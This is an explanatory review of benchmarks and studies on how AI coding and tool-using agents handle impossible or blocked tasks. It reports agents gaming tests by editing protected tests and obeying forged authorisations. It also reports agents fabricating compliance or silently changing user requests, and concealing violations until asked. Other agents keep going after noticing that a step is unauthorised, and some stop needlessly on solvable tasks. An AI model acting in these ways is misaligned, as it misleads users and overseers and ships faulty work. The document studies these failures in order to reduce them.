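ImpossibleBench dates from October 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. It starts from two established collections of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench supplied 103 hard, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench supplied 349 repairs to real software projects with many files. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then produced two impossible versions of each task:

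- In the one-off version, it changed the expected result of a single test, so that the test contradicts the specification.
- In the conflicting version, it added a copy of a test with a different expected result, so that the tests contradict each other.

The conflicting version contains something close to a certificate of infeasibility. If one test requires f(2) to be 4 and another requires it to be 5, anyone can see that no correct function will pass both. In the one-off version, a checker also has to read the specification correctly to see that the task is impossible.

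To validate the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests on each project's official repair and on the unrepaired code. Both versions of the code should fail, so they discarded the 8.8 per cent of one-off tasks and 3.4 per cent of conflicting tasks in which either passed. They did not run this check on the LiveCodeBench tasks because those have no standard solutions. The check is good but not conclusive, since a different correct repair might still pass a one-off test that the official repair fails.

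The agents could read and edit the tests and submit their work several times, with feedback on what had failed. Their instructions told them not to change the tests and to put the specification first. An agent could pass an impossible task only by breaking a rule, so the pass rate on these tasks measures violations directly. On an ordinary benchmark, somebody would have to inspect the code to tell whether an agent that passed had followed the rules.

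GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents broke the rules more often on the impossible versions of easier SWE-bench tasks, so lack of skill doesn't explain these violations well. Anthropic had also tested Claude Opus 4.1 on impossible tasks for its system card, the safety report published with the model, but Zhong and colleagues note that the company did not disclose how it built or scored the tasks.

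### Stricter instructions and a way to flag the task

Zhong and colleagues tried several ways of reducing violations. These are the results on conflicting tasks.

| Model and tasks | Change | Violations before | Violations after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | Strict instructions instead of loose ones | 92% | 1% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | Strict instructions instead of looser ones | 66% | 54% |
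| Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | Strict instructions instead of looser ones | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench | Option to flag the task for a person | 54% | 9% |
| o3, SWE-bench | Option to flag the task for a person | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions required the agent to stop if it found a flawed test, identify the test and explain the flaw. They nearly eliminated GPT-5's violations on the short problems but had much less effect on the realistic repairs.

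Letting an agent flag a task gives it the status code it otherwise lacks. An agent that found an error in the task could submit a set phrase to end the run and ask for human intervention. Part of the improvement may come from ending the run, because the agent then has no further chance to break a rule. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1, so developers have to test it on each model.

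Letting models submit several times, with repeated feedback, raised violations on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent, averaged over all models. It also raised success on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent. A language model that writes optimisation models may similarly loosen a limit if the solver keeps rejecting its code.

These measures seem to reduce performance on solvable tasks little, if at all, though the evidence is thin. Zhong and colleagues describe the loss of performance from the flag option as "relatively small", and the different instructions made no statistically significant difference on the original LiveCodeBench problems. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but lowered success on the original tasks. Success rates also don't show how often an agent flagged a task it could have done, since an agent can also fail a solvable task by writing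 bad code.

### What newer agents do when they know about the conflict

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, September 2026) reports how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash responded to seven of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The opening message told the agents that the tests contradicted each other and that no change to the program could satisfy them, so the experiment measures what agents do about a conflict rather than whether they notice it. The agents could continue working, ask for clarification, escalate to a person, defer, refuse or stop. Zhang counted any change to the protected tests as a violation, even if the agent later undid it.

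In some runs, the message added that another agent had changed the tests, with or without being penalised. In others, it included a forged statement that a person had authorised the change. Across all the instructions and tool sets, agents changed the tests in none of the 150 valid runs without the forged permission and in three of the 52 runs with it. These rates are far lower than GPT-5's in 2025, but the agents in ImpossibleBench were not told at the start that the task was impossible.

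Whether the agents told anyone depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Zhang's instructions let the agent decide how to end the run. A second version, based on ImpossibleBench's, told it to stop if a test was logically flawed but didn't ask it to report the flaw. The table shows how often agents escalated to a person under each version, with the same tools and an opening message that described only the contradiction.

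| Model | Zhang's instructions | Instructions to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 6 runs | 0 of 7 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 7 runs | 0 of 4 runs |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 of 6 runs | 0 of 2 runs |

The change in Fable's behaviour is hard to dismiss, although the numbers are small and an agent that only stopped could still have explained itself in a message. An engineer who wants a report should ask for one explicitly, because an agent told to stop may do so without writing one.

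Stopping at once can also leave useful work undone. Each of the seven projects contained contradictory tests and a real fault that the agent could repair. The most useful response would be to repair the fault, leave the contradictory test failing and tell somebody, much as the data-centre scheduler could run eight jobs and report the ninth.

### When a necessary tool is missing

A request can be free of contradictions and still be impossible because the agent lacks the means to carry it out. In May 2026, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built a test of this kind in three steps:

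1. They gave solvable tasks, each with a fixed set of tools, to several agents.
2. They identified the tools that every successful agent had used.
3. They removed those tools and presented the task again.

For example, an agent asked to make a payment would find that the payment tool was gone. The right answer is to stop. The method produced 1,036 tasks from four existing collections.

A task may not require a tool even if every successful agent used it, just as a plan may exist even if a solver fails to find one. People therefore checked a sample of 283 tasks and confirmed that 94.7 per cent were impossible. The rest could still be done with another tool, so an agent was right to continue.

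The instructions required each agent to judge whether the task was feasible before starting. Averaged over the four collections, agents still continued wrongly on 23.5 per cent of the tasks with GPT-5.5, the best of nine models, and on 73.9 per cent with Qwen3.5-9B, the worst. Continuing until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. Tokens are the units of text that determine the cost of running a model.

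Splitting the work between two models, a planner that breaks the task into steps and an executor that carries them out, reduced wrong continuations considerably, to between 2.6 and 19.6 per cent, depending mostly on the planner. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before either model calls a tool, which exposes a missing one early. However, a planner that stopped on every task would score zero. The main results don't include a rate of needless stops, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

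Some agents returned a correct answer even though the necessary tools were missing. In 91 of 100 such cases checked, the agent produced a final answer without calling any of the required tools. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the public tasks and their solutions during training. If so, an agent could answer a new request just as confidently with nothing to support its answer. It is unclear how often this happened, because for every model the printed counts equal the number of all wrong continuations, including those that the paper elsewhere treats as failures.

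### Stating the conflict or hiding it

An agent that continues with an impossible task may or may not tell the user what it has changed. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four responses to requirements that cannot all be met. Suppose a user wants a day trip by train for under 100 euros, and the cheapest ticket costs 120.

| Response | What the user might receive |
|---|---|
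| States the conflict only | "No train trip is possible for under 100 euros." |
| States the conflict and offers an alternative | The same explanation, with a coach trip for 85 euros |
| Silently changes the request | A plan for the coach trip, with no mention of the train |
| Fabricates compliance | A plan for the train trip with a stated total of 95 euros |

Fabricated compliance is more harmful than a silent change, which at least gives the user a plan that works. With fabricated compliance, the user may not discover the problem until they try to buy the ticket.

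The study covers everyday requests such as travel plans and advice, not programming. Eighteen models attempted 86 tasks three times each, and another language model labelled their behaviour. In a trial covering all 23 kinds of behaviour studied, its labels matched the majority view of three people about 84 per cent of the time. GPT and Claude models, apart from some smaller ones, usually explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Google's models, and to a lesser extent Qwen models, more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear.

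Song and colleagues also asked 14 of the models, ten times each, how they typically handle such conflicts. The models answered every time that they state the conflict and offer an alternative. In practice, they did so in 42.8 per cent of cases on average. The published comparison implies rates of about 75 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 70 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 17 per cent for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 9 per cent for GPT-OSS 120B. A developer therefore can't find out how a model handles conflicts by asking it in general terms.

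Asking about a specific piece of finished work may be more effective. In *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 volunteered none of their violations in the 52 cases where a coding run ended as soon as the code passed its tests. When asked for a report, the models admitted all 55 violations in the study. A company could require such a report for every task. Someone would still have to read it before the code goes into use, and a program that forwards only the test result would discard it, like a script that ignores a solver's status.

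### Recognising a blocked task and acting on it

An agent can notice that a task is impossible and carry on anyway. In October 2026, *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap between noticing and stopping, using altered versions of existing tasks. In one, a user asks an agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed.

In a baseline test with GPT-5.5 on 64 blocked terminal tasks, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 (84.4 per cent) but responded properly in only 26 (40.6 per cent). A proper response meant that the agent invented no result, formally abandoned the task and gave the correct reason. Requiring the correct reason is sensible, because a person given an incorrect one will try to fix the wrong problem.

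Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's investigation of an incident outside benchmarks, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI found that one agent had acknowledged that a proposed step might be unauthorised, yet the activity continued. It also listed persistence on apparently impossible tasks among the contributing patterns.

The agent had the most trouble with obstacles that appeared only during the work. In the online-shop tasks, for example, it might learn that an order belongs to someone else only after looking up the records. Even after the researchers improved its software, the agent abandoned only 44 per cent of the terminal tasks and 24 per cent of the shop tasks with such obstacles. It did better on obstacles visible at the start. A single feasibility check before work begins, as in the missing-tool test, would not catch obstacles that appear later.

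Both of the October studies that tried to improve agents left the model unchanged and adjusted its harness, the surrounding software that supplies instructions, memory, tools and rules for stopping. Chen and colleagues used an automated search over possible harnesses. When the search rewarded only proper abstention, the score on the blocked terminal tasks rose from 45.3 to 93.8 per cent, but these tasks had been used to choose the harness, and they did not test it on new ones. On 32 new blocked shop tasks, an agent whose harness came from the same kind of search responded properly in only eight. The number of new solvable tasks it completed fell from 19 of 32 to 9.

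A search that also rewarded completed tasks avoided this loss. The resulting agent completed 19 of the 32 solvable shop tasks and responded properly to 10 of the 32 blocked ones. With one run per task, two extra successes are too few to show a real improvement on blocked tasks, but the comparison gives a clear reason not to reward abstention alone.

The second study, *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026), had better results on new tasks. It uses pairs of tasks with the same wording, in which only the data, the tools or their rules determine whether the request is possible, so an agent can't pass by learning that certain requests are suspicious. The method alternates between adjusting the harness to correct recent failures and generating new pairs aimed at the remaining weaknesses. Each new harness is scored on a separate set of tasks for correct abstention and for success on both tasks of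 a pair, and is adopted only if neither score falls and at least one improves. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna on 60 new pairs.

| Result | Original harness | Improved harness |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on the impossible task | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| Completed the solvable task | 68.3% | 76.7% |
| Did both | 48.3% | 70.0% |

The same harness improved abstention by an average of 15.3 percentage points across 19 other models. GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model, also reached 70.0 per cent on complete pairs with the original harness, failing at least one task in 18 of the 60 pairs. The new pairs cover different subjects from the ones used to develop the harness, but mostly the same software produced both sets, and people then reviewed them. It is not yet known whether the gains carry over to accidental conflicts in real projects.

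### Agents that stop when the task is possible

An agent that reports every difficult task as impossible would do well on any test that contains only impossible tasks. The studies differ in how well they guard against this.

| Study | Measure of wrongly continuing | Measure of needless stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes on impossible tasks | Indirect: success on the original tasks |
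| Zhang | Changes to protected tests | None, because all seven tasks contain a conflict |
| Cheng and colleagues | Continuing without a necessary tool | Indirect: success on the original tasks |
| Song and colleagues | Changed or broken requirements that the user isn't told about | None, because the labels apply only to real conflicts |
| Luo and colleagues | Failure to abstain on the impossible task of a pair | Indirect: completion of the solvable task of the pair |
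| Chen and colleagues | Failure to abandon a blocked task for the right reason | Direct: needless abstentions, counted separately from failures |

Success on solvable tasks is only an indirect measure of needless stopping because it also depends on skill. If an agent completes 70 per cent of them, the other 30 per cent may be needless stops, honest failures or a mixture. Chen and colleagues count needless stops separately. On 45 solvable terminal tasks, each attempted three times, the agent selected only for abstention stopped needlessly in six of 135 runs (4.4 per cent), compared with one (0.7 per cent) for the agent selected on both goals. With so few needless stops, the exact rates are uncertain.

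Even a low rate of needless stops can matter, because most real tasks are presumably solvable. Suppose 50 tasks in 1,000 are impossible and an agent correctly flags 45 of them. If it also flags 4.4 per cent of the 950 solvable tasks, it makes 42 false reports, and almost half of all its reports are wrong. At 0.7 per cent, it makes about seven false reports, or 13 per cent of the total. Tests that pair each impossible task with a solvable one can't show this directly, because half of their tasks are impossible.

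Repeated reports about one fault add to the burden, as with pump alerts. In one of Zhang's runs, three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol working together escalated ten times, always about the same faulty editing tool. A system could combine such reports into one.

The harm from each error depends on the task. A needless stop on a small repair might delay a programmer by a few minutes, while a concealed violation could put faulty code into use. Still, a company that runs thousands of routine tasks overnight may lose a day's work if its agents stop too readily. It should respond by making the agents' reports easy to check, rather than by discouraging them.

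Chen and colleagues distinguish between what a task permits and what an agent can achieve, and an agent's report should make the same distinction. If two tests contradict each other, the agent can quote both so that a programmer can confirm the conflict in seconds. If a tool or record is missing, the agent can name it and say where it looked. If the agent has tried several approaches without success, it should report the task as unresolved, as a solver does when it runs out of time.

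A system can also ask the agent to reconsider before alerting anyone. In the shop tasks, Chen and colleagues found that one neutral request to reconsider corrected 57.9 per cent of the agent's wrong judgements about feasibility and reversed 2.5 per cent of the right ones. On solvable tasks, it turned 12 of 347 correct judgements into needless stops. In the terminal tasks, it corrected none of the runs in which the agent had failed to abandon a blocked task. Asking the agent to reconsider may therefore filter out some false reports, but it can't replace evidence that a person can check.
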